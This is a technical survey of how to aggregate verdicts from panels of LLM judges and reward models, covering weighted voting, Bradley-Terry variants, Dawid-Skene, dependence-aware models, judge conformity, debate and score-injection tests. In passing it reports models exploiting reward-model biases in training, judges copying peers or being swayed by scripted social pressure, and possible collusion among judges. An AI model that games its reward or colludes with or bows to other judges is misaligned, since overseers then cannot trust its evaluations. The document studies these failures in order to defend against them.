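Suppose a model writes 16 answers, 14 of them almost equally good and two harmful. Two judges rank an ordinary answer 14th and a harmful one 15th. The third judge ranks mostly by wording, and puts the harmful answer first and the ordinary one 14th. The harmful answer's mean rank is 10.3 and the ordinary answer's is 14, so if the developer rewarded lower mean ranks in GRPO, the harmful answer would get the higher advantage. Its serious fault puts it only one place below the ordinary answer on two lists, while trivial differences in wording put it 13 places above on the third.

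### Weighted votes and voting power

When judges choose between two options, the developer can give each judge a weight and pick the option with more than half of the total. A judge's weight can differ greatly from its power to decide the verdict. With weights of 4, 1 and 1, the first judge has a majority alone, so it is a dictator. With weights of 3, 2 and 2, any two judges form a majority and no judge can decide alone, so all three have equal power.

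The Banzhaf index measures this power. For judge i in a panel of n, it is

βᵢ = (number of ways the other judges can vote such that i's vote decides the verdict) / 2ⁿ⁻¹

The denominator is the number of ways the other judges can vote.

| Weights | Needed to win | Power of each judge |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 1, 1 | 4 of 6 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 3, 2, 2 | 4 of 7 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 |
| 3, 3, 3, 1 | 6 of 10 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
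| 3, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 of 7 | 7/8, 1/8, 1/8, 1/8, 1/8 |

In the last row, one judge has three times the weight of each other judge and seven times the power. In the row above, the last judge has a tenth of the total weight but can never affect a verdict.

The index treats every pattern of votes as equally likely, so it depends only on the voting rule, not on how the judges actually vote. Judges agree far more often than they would if they voted at random, and judges that always vote together can hold a majority even if none of them holds one alone. The pivotal counts described earlier use the judges' actual votes.

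A high power index is sometimes justified. Suppose the judges' errors are independent, the two options are equally likely to be right in advance, and judge i is right with probability pᵢ. By Bayes' rule, the most accurate verdict comes from weighting each judge by log(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)). For judges that are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time, the weights are 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41, so the first judge outweighs the other two combined and is a dictator. A simple majority vote would be right 79% of the time, 11 points less often than the first judge alone. For accuracies of 80%, 70% and 70%, the formula gives all three judges equal power, because any two outweigh the third.

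### Learning each judge's weight from its comparisons

These weights require accuracy figures, which usually means human labels. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, published at the machine learning conference ICML, estimate the judges' reliability without labels. Their method, BT-σ, uses each judge's stated probability that one answer is better than another, averaged over both orders of presentation. It extends the Bradley-Terry model with one extra number for each judge:

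P(judge k prefers i to j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ)/σₖ)

Here sᵢ is the quality of answer i, which is the same for all judges, and σₖ describes judge k. A small σₖ means the judge's probabilities respond sharply to differences in quality, and a large one means they stay near 50%. The method finds the values of s and σ that best fit all the comparisons. The gap between a judge's stated probability and the model's prediction counts in proportion to 1/σₖ, so judges with a small σ have more influence on the ranking. If every σ is the same, the result depends only on the judges' average probabilities.

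Qian and colleagues tested eight small open-weight judges on news summaries (SummEval), conversational replies (Topical-Chat) and search results (NovelEval). The table shows the average rank correlation with human ratings. The last column gives the result for Gemma-2-9B, the best single judge, using whichever ordinary Bradley-Terry fit produced the higher correlation.

| Dataset | Average probability | Ordinary Bradley-Terry | BT-σ | Best single judge |
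|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | 0.452 | 0.494 | 0.505 | 0.504 |
| Topical-Chat | 0.546 | 0.585 | 0.599 | 0.637 |
| NovelEval | 0.436 | 0.453 | 0.469 | 0.453 |

BT-σ beat simple averaging on all three datasets, but on the first two most of the gain came from fitting a Bradley-Terry model. Giving each judge its own σ added between 0.011 and 0.016. Gemma alone matched the whole panel on SummEval and clearly beat it on Topical-Chat, although a developer without labels wouldn't know to choose Gemma. The NovelEval result is based on only seven questions, because the judges' preferences were close to random on the other 14.

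The estimated σ mostly reflects whether a judge contradicts itself, for example by preferring i to j, j to k, and k to i. 1/σ correlated with the absence of such cycles at 0.90 on SummEval and 0.93 on Topical-Chat, but with the judge's agreement with people at only 0.72 and 0.67. Consistency is therefore an imperfect guide to accuracy. For example, a judge that always prefers the longer answer never contradicts itself. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that if most of the judges share such a bias, the combined ranking may keep it, because without labels no method can tell a consistently biased majority from a correct minority.

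BT-σ can also let one confident judge dominate, because a wide score scale can become extreme probabilities. Suppose the developer converts the running example's scores to probabilities with the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula. A prefers w to z with 67% probability, while C prefers z to w with near certainty. The best BT-σ fit then adopts C's entire order and gives A and B almost no weight, since this matches C's confident preferences and only slightly worsens the fit to the less certain ones.

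If the method uses only the direction of each preference, its result agrees with A and B instead. Qian and colleagues tested this variant too, and its correlation with human ratings was 0.602 on Topical-Chat but only 0.483 on SummEval. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) uses yes-or-no comparisons to fit a very similar model, so it also works with judges whose developers don't reveal the probabilities that BT-σ needs.

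### Evidence from selection and training

Few experiments have combined the ranks of several reward models in best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and even fewer have directly tested this approach against a dominant member. In *Follow-Your-Preference++*, described earlier, averaging ranks didn't stop models from exploiting the reward models' biases.

In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used rankings in reinforcement learning, but with only one evaluator. Their reward model compares the answers in a group and rewards each in proportion to the number of others it beats. The trained model scored 41.3% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 35.8% when the reward was based on the evaluator's stated probabilities. They argue that win counts reflect how far apart the answers are in quality. But if the comparisons contain no ties or cycles, four answers always get 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins, which GRPO turns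 into advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, whether the best answer is much better than the rest or only slightly better.

The closest test of whether votes can limit a dominant evaluator comes from image generation. In *BalancedDPO*, Tamboli, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of outputs marked better and worse, without a separate reinforcement learning step. Four scorers with different scales determined which image in each pair was better. HPS and PickScore predict human preferences, CLIP measures how well an image matches the prompt, and the fourth scores aesthetic quality. The table shows how often the trained model beat the original according to each scorer.

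| Source of the labels | HPS | CLIP | PickScore | Aesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic score alone | 52.2% | 26.9% | 56.2% | 57.6% |
| Sum of raw scores | 69.7% | 31.7% | 53.5% | 53.5% |
| Sum of z-scores | 84.3% | 42.5% | 60.3% | 62.2% |
| Majority vote | 85.2% | 78.5% | 64.3% | 69.4% |

When the model was trained on sums of the raw scores, its images matched prompts less well, much as they did when it was trained on the aesthetic score alone, so a scorer with a wide scale may have dominated the sum. Majority vote did best on all four measures, but the same four scorers both chose the training labels and graded the results, so we can't tell from these figures whether people would prefer the images. The comparison with z-scores may also overstate the advantage of voting. Tamboli and colleagues calculated z-scores across whole training batches, so differences between prompts could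 have distorted the balance between scorers.

An even number of voters can also tie. When the four scorers split two against two, the paper's formula gives a label of zero, which removes the pair from training, but according to the accompanying text, the second image wins.

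## Accounting for evaluators that err together, influence each other or collude

Medians and majority votes protect a panel only while bad verdicts are in the minority. Suppose three of five judges share a blind spot and give a faulty answer 9 out of 10, while the other two notice the fault and give it 2 and 3. The median is 9, and it would be 9 whatever the other two gave, because the middle of the five scores always comes from the three that match. If the judges vote on whether the answer is acceptable, it passes 3–2. The geometric median is also 9, because a majority of the judges gave that score. The plain mean is 6.4, so the two careful judges have more influence here than under the robust rules.

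The median of five scores has a breakdown point of 3/5, so at least three judges must fail together to corrupt it. If each judge fails on 10% of answers and the failures are independent, this happens on only 0.9% of answers. But Acharya and colleagues measured correlations of 0.45 to 0.53 between judges' failures in their panels. With a correlation of 0.5, three or more judges fail together on 8.4% of answers, so the panel is hardly safer than a single judge.

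The 8.4% comes from a formula in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*. The formula assumes that some items are harder than others for every judge, so the chance q that a judge is right varies from item to item. If judges are right with average probability p and their votes have correlation ρ, then q follows a beta distribution with parameters ps and (1 − p)s, where s = 1/ρ − 1. The panel's accuracy is the chance that a majority is right, averaged over this distribution.

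### The effective number of votes

A simpler formula, from Leslie Kish's 1965 book *Survey Sampling*, converts a panel of k judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective number of votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. If each judge's error has variance v, the average of k errors has variance v(1 + (k − 1)φ)/k, and the average of n independent errors has variance v/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the formula.

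To measure φ, the developer needs correct labels. Each judge gets a 1 for every item it judges wrongly and a 0 for every other item. φ is the correlation between two judges' lists, averaged over all pairs. Suppose two judges are each wrong on 30% of items. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 9%. If both are wrong on 17% instead, the correlation between their errors is (0.17 − 0.09) / (0.3 × 0.7), or about 0.38.

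With nine judges and an average correlation of 0.391, the result is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. At the same correlation, five judges would give 1.95, and adding more judges could never raise the result above 1 / 0.391 = 2.56.

The formula gives every judge equal weight, so it can understate how much independent information the panel provides. Suppose three of five judges are exact copies and the other two are independent. Three of the ten pairs have a correlation of 1 and the rest have 0, so φ is 0.3 and the panel has 2.27 effective votes. A developer who counted the three copies as one judge would have three effective votes.

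### Nine judges and about two votes

The figure of 0.391 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, which Guneet Kohli of Apple published in May 2026. The nine judges, from seven companies, were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3.

Three of the four datasets, MNLI, SNLI and AlphaNLI, come from ChaosNLI, in which 100 people labeled every item. In MNLI and SNLI, the judge decides whether a statement follows from a text, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it chooses the more plausible of two explanations. Kohli sampled 1,000 items from each dataset, split equally among low, medium and high human disagreement, and counted the most common human label as correct. The fourth dataset was 1,000 pairs of answers from RewardBench.

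To predict how well independent judges would do, Kohli estimated how often each judge confused one label with another at each of the three levels of human disagreement, then used those rates to simulate each judge's vote separately.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Predicted accuracy if independent | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |
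| Actual majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |

The panel beat its best member only on MNLI, by two items in 1,000. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy added only 0.2 points on MNLI and nothing on the other three, even though Kohli used correct labels to set the weights.

Correlation explains almost all of the MNLI result. The nine judges averaged 67.5% accuracy. For that accuracy and a correlation of 0.391, the beta formula predicts that a majority is right on 70.9% of items, all nine are right on 28.8%, and all nine are wrong on 4.7%. The observed figures were 72.0%, 29.0% and 5.1%. Unanimity is therefore much weaker evidence than it would be from independent judges. When all nine judges gave the same label, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, rather than about 0.02%.

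Some of these shared errors are debatable. Of the 51 MNLI items that every judge got wrong, 36 were in the third of items on which people disagreed most, and on average 35% of people had chosen the panel's answer. Kohli attributes only 6.8% of the gap between predicted and actual accuracy to shared difficulty, but difficulty in the simulation is based on how much people disagreed, so an item that is easy for people but hard for every language model counts as dependence. The distinction matters little to a developer, because the judges vote the same way in either case.

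Changing the wording of the prompt, the order of the labels or the randomness of the judges' output left the effective number between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94 and accuracy to 69.2%.

Adding more judges doesn't help much either. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested 32 judges on the three ChaosNLI datasets and found between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes. They also measured how well the judges' votes reproduce the spread of human opinion. If 60% of people choose one label, 30% another and 10% the third, a good panel would divide its votes in roughly those proportions. By this standard, the 32 judges did as well as 2.3 randomly chosen people on MNLI, 3.8 on SNLI and 3.4 on AlphaNLI. An unlimited number of similar judges would raise these figures only to about 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7.

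### The original panel of smaller judges

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) popularized the idea of replacing one large judge with several small ones. At the time, developers commonly used GPT-4 as their only judge. The team, at the AI company Cohere, instead combined three cheaper models: Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. The panel decided by majority vote whether answers to factual questions were correct, and compared chatbots by averaging its members' scores.

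For the factual questions, the table shows agreement with human annotators, corrected for chance. The last row shows the correlation between each judge's ranking of chatbots and the public ranking on Chatbot Arena.

| | Panel | GPT-4 | Best panel member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.763 | 0.627 | 0.749 |
| TriviaQA | 0.906 | 0.841 | 0.902 |
| HotpotQA | 0.867 | 0.830 | 0.873 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.917 | 0.817 | 0.883 |

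The panel beat GPT-4 on all four tests and cost about one-seventh as much. This doesn't contradict Kohli's results, because the baselines differ. Verga and colleagues compared their panel mainly with a larger model outside it, while Kohli compared a nine-judge panel with its best member. (Kohli describes the 2024 baseline as the average individual judge, which isn't quite right.) The 2024 panel narrowly beat its own best member on two of the three question sets, narrowly lost to it on the third, HotpotQA, and beat it more clearly on Chatbot Arena. Kohli's panel also did well against its average member, with a gain of 4.5 points on MNLI.

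GPT-4, the single judge the panel was compared with, also performed worse than its reputation suggested. When Verga and colleagues told it not to overthink, its agreement with people on Natural Questions rose from 0.627 to 0.725, which removed most of the panel's lead.

Mixing judges from different companies also dilutes each judge's favoritism toward its own answers, a benefit that an effective number of votes doesn't capture. On one set of questions, each judge that was also being tested overrated its own answers more than any other judge did. On HotpotQA, the panel's error in estimating a model's accuracy varied across models with a standard deviation of 2.2 points, compared with 6.1 for GPT-3.5 alone.

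### Estimating reliability without labels

Like BT-σ, the Dawid-Skene method, from 1979, needs no correct labels. It estimates the labels and the judges' reliability together:

1. Guess each item's label by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct and estimate how often each judge confuses one label with another.
3. Recompute the probability of each label, giving more weight to judges that seem reliable.
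4. Repeat the last two steps until the estimates settle.

The third step assumes that judges err independently once the true label is fixed. A bloc of judges that vote together breaks this assumption and can gain too much weight as a result. Suppose three of five judges always vote together and are right 70% of the time, while the other two are independent and each right 80% of the time. The bloc wins every majority vote, so the method's first guesses are the bloc's votes. The method then scores the bloc against its own votes and estimates that it is right 100% of the time. The two better judges each agree with the bloc on 62% of items, so their estimated accuracy is 62%. The next round gives the bloc even more weight, and the method settles on the bloc's verdicts, which are right 70% of the time.

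Correct labels would solve this particular problem. With the log-odds weights described earlier, the bloc's three votes have a total weight of 2.54, and the other two judges' votes have a total weight of 2.77. The two better judges win whenever they agree, the bloc decides when they don't, and the panel is right 86.4% of the time. But the method would still be overconfident when the bloc breaks a tie, reporting a 93% chance of being right instead of 70%. And if the bloc had a fourth member, its total weight would be 3.39 and it would win every time again.

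On Kohli's data, Dawid-Skene lowered accuracy on MNLI from 72.0% to 70.7% and raised it on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 89.5%. The AlphaNLI gain closed 10.5% of the gap to independent voting, the best result of any stable method. Kohli also tried weights computed from the matrix of error correlations, which favor evaluators that don't err together. These raised RewardBench accuracy from 92.7% to 94.1% but lowered AlphaNLI accuracy to 86.2%.

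### Modeling what the judges share

Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, assume that judges' scores reflect true quality and hidden factors that several judges share, such as a preference for long answers. They start with the inverse of the covariance matrix of the judges' scores, which shows how two judges' scores move together after accounting for all the others. They split this matrix into two parts, one for direct links between particular judges and one for a few hidden factors that affect many judges. They take the strongest factor to be quality and weight each judge by how closely its scores follow that factor.

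CARE's weak point is its assumption that judges respond more strongly to quality than to any other factor. If they all respond more strongly to length, CARE will return an estimate of length. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated answers to identify the quality factor when this assumption is doubtful.

The tests of CARE used 11 to 20 small judges and 12 datasets. On the six datasets with numerical scores, CARE's average error was 17.4% lower than that of the plain mean. On the other six, which asked for a category or a preference, the better of CARE's two versions was the most accurate method on five. The choice of version matters a lot. On SHP, a set of human preferences between Reddit comments, one version was right 69.5% of the time and the other 54.3%, while majority vote was right 62.6% of the time. On two safety datasets, Dawid-Skene was right about 55% of the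 time, compared with about 70% for majority vote. A bloc could have caused this, but the paper doesn't investigate why it happened.

Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, use a model from physics that describes how neighboring magnets influence each other. For yes-or-no votes, the probability of a particular set of votes when the true label is y is proportional to

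exp(sum of hⱼJⱼ over judges + sum of WⱼₖJⱼJₖ over pairs of judges)

Jⱼ is 1 if judge j votes yes and 0 otherwise. The number hⱼ sets how readily judge j votes yes when the label is y. Wⱼₖ is positive if judges j and k tend to vote yes together, and negative if they tend not to.

If the pair terms are the same for both labels, the best rule is still a weighted vote, with weights that account for the overlap. If they differ, agreement among the judges is itself evidence about the label, which a weighted vote can't use. For example, judges might vote alike on toxic comments, whether they call them toxic or harmless, and split on harmless ones.

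Balasubramanian and colleagues constructed an example in which judges 1 and 3 usually agree and judge 2 usually opposes them. Suppose judge 1 votes no and judges 2 and 3 vote yes. A method that uses each judge's true error rates but assumes they err independently gives a 97% chance that the correct answer is yes. The true chance is 4%, because this combination of votes, though rare whichever answer is correct, is 25 times less likely when the answer is yes than when it is no.

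They fitted the model to unlabeled votes from six judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. Compared with majority vote, the model raised accuracy from 80% to 90% on judging whether a passage answered a question, from 69% to 79% on toxic comments, and from 60% to 68% on spotting false summaries. In a later poster with a larger panel, Balasubramanian and colleagues report similar gains over weighted voting.

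### Why these gains and the nine-judge result can both be right

Kohli's conclusion that no weighting scheme can get a third independent vote out of about 2.2 effective ones is too strong as a general claim. The effective number describes an equal-weight average, and the panel with three copies shows that a better weighting can sometimes recover more. The nine-judge study also offers only limited evidence for the conclusion, because Dawid-Skene and accuracy weighting both ignore correlation, the one method that used correlation was unstable, and Kohli did not run CARE or an Ising model.

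The main results of the other two papers compare the new methods with majority votes, averages and older weighting methods, but not with the best single judge. An Ising model that raises accuracy from 69% to 79% may still do worse than one of the six judges it combines. Kohli's panels looked poor mainly because they were compared with the best single judge.

The panels also differ. CARE's judges had between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters, so many were weak, and weak judges leave more room for improvement. They also gave graded scores, which carry more information than Kohli's single labels. A developer with a few hundred correct labels can compare majority vote, the best judge and a dependence-aware method to find out which works best for a particular panel, using items that weren't used to fit or choose any of them.

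### Judges that see each other's verdicts

Some panels let judges read each other's verdicts in the hope that discussion will correct mistakes, but this also lets one judge sway the others.

Suppose five judges are each right 70% of the time. If they vote independently, the majority is right 83.7% of the time and matches any given judge's verdict on 75% of items. Now suppose the other four judges can see the first judge's verdict, and each copies it half the time and otherwise votes independently. The majority then matches the first judge's verdict on 95% of items, and its accuracy falls to 73.0%. The first judge dominates because the others copy it, even though it is no more accurate than they are and its vote has no extra weight.

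Language models copy their peers. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) reviews experiments in which models read other participants' answers before giving their own. In one experiment, models conformed more when more peers agreed and when those peers sounded more confident. Models with less confidence in their own answer also conformed more. In another, all eleven models conformed to some extent, though larger ones conformed less.

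A speaker's apparent identity also affects how much it influences other models. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) found that models conformed more to a speaker when it was described as influential or shown to have peers' endorsement. Four of the six models also conformed more when their votes were public. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) reports that models give more weight to human experts than to other language models. A line in the prompt about a judge's credentials could therefore make that judge dominant.

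In *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, Hu and Qu (2026) tested how conformity affects a majority vote. Six small open-weight models judged whether content was unsafe, first alone and then after reading a message from six simulated peers. In one example, all six models judged the question "What's the best way to gut a fish?" safe, but changed their verdict after the peers called it unsafe.

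| | Average judge's false alarms | Panel's false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Judging alone | 36.4% | 21.6% |
| Six peers present but abstaining | 56.5% | 43.0% |
| Six peers wrongly saying "unsafe" | 87.5% | 100% |

A single wrong peer raised the rate at which judges abandoned a correct "safe" verdict by about 12 percentage points. Judges that disagreed with their peers switched to "unsafe" 75% of the time but to "safe" only 17% of the time, so the share of harmful content the panel missed hardly changed.

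The panel's 100% is what independent voting would produce from judges with such high error rates. The message harmed the panel by making each judge less accurate, and when most judges are usually wrong, a majority vote raises the error rate further. A developer who checked only the correlation between errors could miss this. The experiment is a limited guide to real panels because the peers were scripted text, their message also contained an answer that a judge might take as information, and the few proprietary models that Hu and Qu tried varied widely.

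### Debate and meta-judging

*Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, Findings of EMNLP 2025) compared two common ways of letting judges interact. In debate, one model gave a verdict on two answers, a critic responded, and the first model could revise its verdict over three rounds. The critic's prompt encouraged it to disagree. In meta-judging, several models gave separate verdicts, and another model either selected one of them or wrote its own.

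The study measured four biases by making changes that shouldn't affect the final verdict and counting how often it stayed the same. It swapped the order of the answers, lengthened one of them, added a claim that most people preferred one, or asked for reasoning first.

Debate made verdicts less stable, almost entirely in the first round. When DeepSeek-V3 debated a copy of itself on pairs from the MT-Bench benchmark, its consistency when the order of each pair was swapped fell from 82.1% to 71.5% after one round and was 71.7% after three. GPT-4o-mini fell from 79.3% to 66.7% after one round. Meta-judging changed consistency much less, and drops were typically within two percentage points. On the study's other dataset, GPT-4o-mini's consistency as meta-judge rose from 79.3% to 85.4% with the largest pool of verdicts.

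The critic's own bias seems to affect consistency. Ma and colleagues also used a critic whose architecture prevents it from favoring an answer because of its position. With this critic, GPT-4o-mini's consistency was 81.7% after the first round and 83.1% after the third. Adding the same unbiased model to a meta-judge's pool made little difference, because the meta-judge didn't prefer its verdicts.

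These figures measure stability, and a judge that is always wrong in the same way would score 100%. Part of the drop in debate may be noise, since a critic that argues against every verdict can push a close decision either way. The result is still a good reason not to assume that discussion removes bias. Both designs also make one model a dominant evaluator by giving it the final word, so the developer should measure that model's accuracy and bias separately.

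### Shared error, conformity and collusion

Judges can vote alike for three reasons. With shared error, they judge separately but make the same mistakes, perhaps because they learned from similar data. With conformity, a judge changes its verdict after seeing another judge's. With collusion, judges coordinate to produce a result other than their honest assessment.

The evidence for shared error is strong, because several teams have measured it in real panels, on different tasks and with dozens of models. The evidence for conformity is good for individual models facing scripted peers, but thinner for panels whose members read each other's real verdicts. None of the experiments in this section tested for collusion. The closest work is theoretical. Balasubramanian and colleagues cite methods for handling annotators who may be hostile and correlated in any way, but those methods need some correct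 labels.

A developer can separate conformity from shared error by recording each judge's verdict before showing it the others', then counting how often the verdict changes and in which direction. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) describes a simple stress test based on Solomon Asch's 1951 conformity experiments, in which the judge answers after being shown the same wrong answer from seven peers. Asch's human participants went along with the group on about 32% of such trials.

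Votes alone can't distinguish collusion from shared error, because both make judges wrong together. Precautions that make collusion harder include running each judge in a separate session, hiding who else is on the panel, and comparing a random sample of verdicts with human labels. The first two also prevent conformity, but only the comparison with human labels helps against shared error.

### Giving each cluster one vote

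The practical remedy for a bloc is to identify it and give it a single vote in the panel. The developer collects independent verdicts on labeled items, computes the error correlation for every pair of judges, and groups judges whose correlation exceeds some cut-off. Each group's vote can be, for example, the majority verdict of its members.

Knowing which company made each judge is a poor substitute for measuring the correlations between judges. In Kohli's panel, two judges from the same company had an average correlation of about 0.44 on MNLI, against 0.39 for judges from different companies. The three most correlated pairs were Claude and Gemini (0.60), GPT-4o and Claude (0.59), and Mistral and DeepSeek (0.56), all from different companies. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven companies, the effective number of votes was 1.93, lower than the 2.09 for an average group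 of seven. Grouping the nine judges with a correlation cut-off of 0.56 gives six clusters. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini share one vote, Mistral and DeepSeek share another, and the remaining four judges have one each.

Giving each cluster one vote can raise a panel's accuracy without requiring knowledge of which judges are better. In the example with a bloc of three judges at 70% and two independent judges at 80%, it raises accuracy from 70% to 86.4%. But if the bloc is right 85% of the time and the other two judges only 60%, it lowers accuracy from 85% to 76.8%. Good judges often agree because they are right, and they tend to err on the same hard items, so clustering can merge them into one vote. A judge that votes at random gets a full vote because its errors are unrelated to anyone else's. Weighting each cluster by its measured accuracy avoids the loss in the second example, because the bloc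 then outweighs the other two judges combined.

Results from Li and colleagues suggest that replacing redundant judges can improve a panel's accuracy even when the replacements are less accurate. They started with the five or seven most accurate of their 32 judges and swapped out at most two. The judges they removed ranked in the top six for accuracy, and those they added ranked 15th or lower. In all eight cases they tried, the swaps raised the panel's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points and increased a measure of its diversity by 25% to 56%. The accuracy gains are small, and Li and colleagues measured them on the same items they used to choose the panels, so some may be luck.

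The main drawback is the need for labels. Kohli's estimate of the effective number settled after about 200 to 300 items, but those judges were wrong on about a third of MNLI. A judge that is right 95% of the time makes only about ten errors on 200 items, too few to estimate a correlation reliably, so panels of accurate judges need many more labelled items. The clusters may also change with the task. On RewardBench, coming from the same company raised the correlation between two judges by 0.11, more than twice as much as on MNLI.

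## Testing a panel by rescoring and by injecting bad judges

A developer can test an aggregation rule on the panel's own log, without new model calls, before relying on it. The simplest test is to recompute the logged results under another rule and see how much they change. A more demanding test replaces some of the logged scores with bad ones and measures how well each rule performs with them.

### Recomputing results under another rule

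*DLawBench*, the benchmark of legal consultations, takes the median when all three of its judges (GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) score a model's work. It compares the median with the mean on 168,383 three-judge scores, each between 0 and 1.

| What the judges scored | Average difference between median and mean | Share differing by more than 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Did the memo address the required legal issues? | 0.066 | 51.3% |
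| Did the model ask the client the right questions? | 0.061 | 50.3% |
| Did the memo cover the facts? | 0.037 | 27.3% |
| Did the memo's claims have support? | 0.037 | 28.7% |
| Did the memo treat the facts correctly? | 0.035 | 25.9% |

The two measures that moved most are the ones that call for the most professional judgement about a particular case. Two headline scores, each an average of two of these measures, moved by 0.040 and 0.038. (The counts for all seven add up to 195,451, so the stated total may leave some out.)

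A little algebra shows what these differences measure. If the three scores are a ≤ b ≤ c, then

mean − median = [(c − b) − (b − a)] / 3

A difference above 0.05 therefore means that one outer judge is more than 0.15 further from the middle score than the other outer judge. One judge stood apart by that much on about half of the scores for legal issues. The largest possible difference is 1/3, which occurs when two judges give 0 and the third gives 1, and four of the measures reached it at least once. But scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 have the same mean and median, so a small difference doesn't prove that the judges agreed.

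The developers chose the median because each score is built from yes-or-no decisions, such as whether the model asked a particular question. If two judges say yes and one says no, the median is 1, as in a majority vote, while the mean is 0.67, which matches no judge's verdict. This argument is convincing when the score is a single decision but weaker when it is the share of several decisions marked yes. Suppose three judges each find that the model asked one of three questions, but each names a different question. The median score is 1/3, although a majority vote on each question would give zero. A developer who wants majority verdicts would need to take the vote on each decision before calculating the share.

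Rescoring shows how much the results depend on the rule, but not which rule is right. Legal experts agreed with the *DLawBench* panel on 95.5% of 422 items, which supports the panel's verdicts but doesn't compare the two rules. To find out which is right, the developer would have to score the same consultations by hand and measure each rule's error, ideally on cases where the rules differ most.

The table also doesn't show whether any model would change rank, because differences in opposite directions can cancel over hundreds of consultations. This is worth checking because judges don't score models from their own company, and when one drops out, *DLawBench* takes the mean of the other two. Eight of the 26 models, including the top five, therefore get the mean of two scores, while the other 18 get the median of three. A single harsh judge can lower a mean of two much more easily than a median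 of three. Recomputing the whole ranking with the mean would at least apply one rule to every model.

### Replacing scores at random

Acharya and colleagues ran the most thorough injection test so far. They used 13 open-weight judges, with 4 to 675 billion parameters, to score answers from three benchmarks. HelpSteer 2 supplied 1,000 answers that people had rated from 0 to 4 on five attributes. UltraFeedback supplied another 1,000, with GPT-4's ratings from 1 to 5 on four attributes as the standard. HelpSteer 3 supplied human preferences between pairs of answers. The paper's setup description gives 2,017 pairs, but its data table gives 100.

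From these judges they formed four panels of three, with 21 to 89 billion parameters in total. They then went through every judge's score for every answer and, with a fixed probability of up to 50%, replaced it with one of four kinds of bad score:

- Zeros: the usual result of a parser failure.
- Inverted scores: the mirror image of the correct score, so that 3 out of 4 becomes 1.
- Random extremes: the lowest or highest possible score on each attribute, with equal chance.
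- Far outliers: the correct score plus 10, plus a random number from a Cauchy distribution, which produces enormous values so often that it has no mean or variance.

They combined the scores using the mean, the per-attribute median and the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to the judges' score lists). They measured accuracy with root mean square error, the square root of the average squared difference from the reference scores.

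Far outliers had the biggest effect. When they replaced 40% of the scores on HelpSteer 2, the largest panel's error was about 4,951 using the mean and 9.2 using the geometric median.

The gaps were far smaller when bad scores stayed within the scale. With 30% random extremes, the 38-billion-parameter panel had an error of about 1.45 under the mean and 1.18 under the geometric median, which is 19% lower. This was also the kind of fault on which the per-attribute median did worse than the geometric median. With zeros or inverted scores, the errors under the mean and the geometric median differed by no more than about 0.3 on the largest panel. Acharya and colleagues claim in their conference abstract that errors fall by one to three orders of magnitude for both far outliers and random extremes, but the figures in the full paper support this only for far outliers.

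On clean data, the geometric median's extra error was typically 0.9%, and the 6.4% mentioned earlier was the worst case. This extra error is worth accepting if bad scores are at all common.

The same panel also beat Mistral Large 3, a single judge with 675 billion parameters, whose error was 1.55 when 30% of its scores were random extremes. The comparison favors any panel, because the other judges on a panel can outvote a bad score. The test gave the single judge bad scores on 30% of answers, whereas two or more of a panel's three scores were bad on about 22%. Error fell sharply as panels grew from one judge to three, and adding a fourth made little difference.

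The mean's slight advantage under unbiased noise comes from a control experiment in which Acharya and colleagues replaced judges' scores with the reference score plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.8. Replacing more scores made all three rules more accurate, so the noisy replacements were better than the judges' real scores. The control therefore doesn't show what happens when a judge gets noisier. Adding noise to the judge's own scores would test that.

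### What random replacement can and can't show

A median of three scores fails when two of them are bad. If each score is bad with the same probability, independently of the others, this happens on the following share of answers:

| Share of scores replaced | Answers with two or three bad scores |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% |
| 20% | 10.4% |
| 30% | 21.6% |
| 40% | 35.2% |
| 50% | 50.0% |

At 40%, every kind of median fails to protect the panel on more than a third of answers. With an error of 9.2 on a scale from 0 to 4, the geometric median is useless. A program that ignored the judges and gave every answer a 2 would never be wrong by more than 2 points on any attribute. The ratio of about 540 between the mean's error and the geometric median's could also be very different in another run, because the mean's error depends mostly on the few largest numbers the Cauchy distribution happened to produce.

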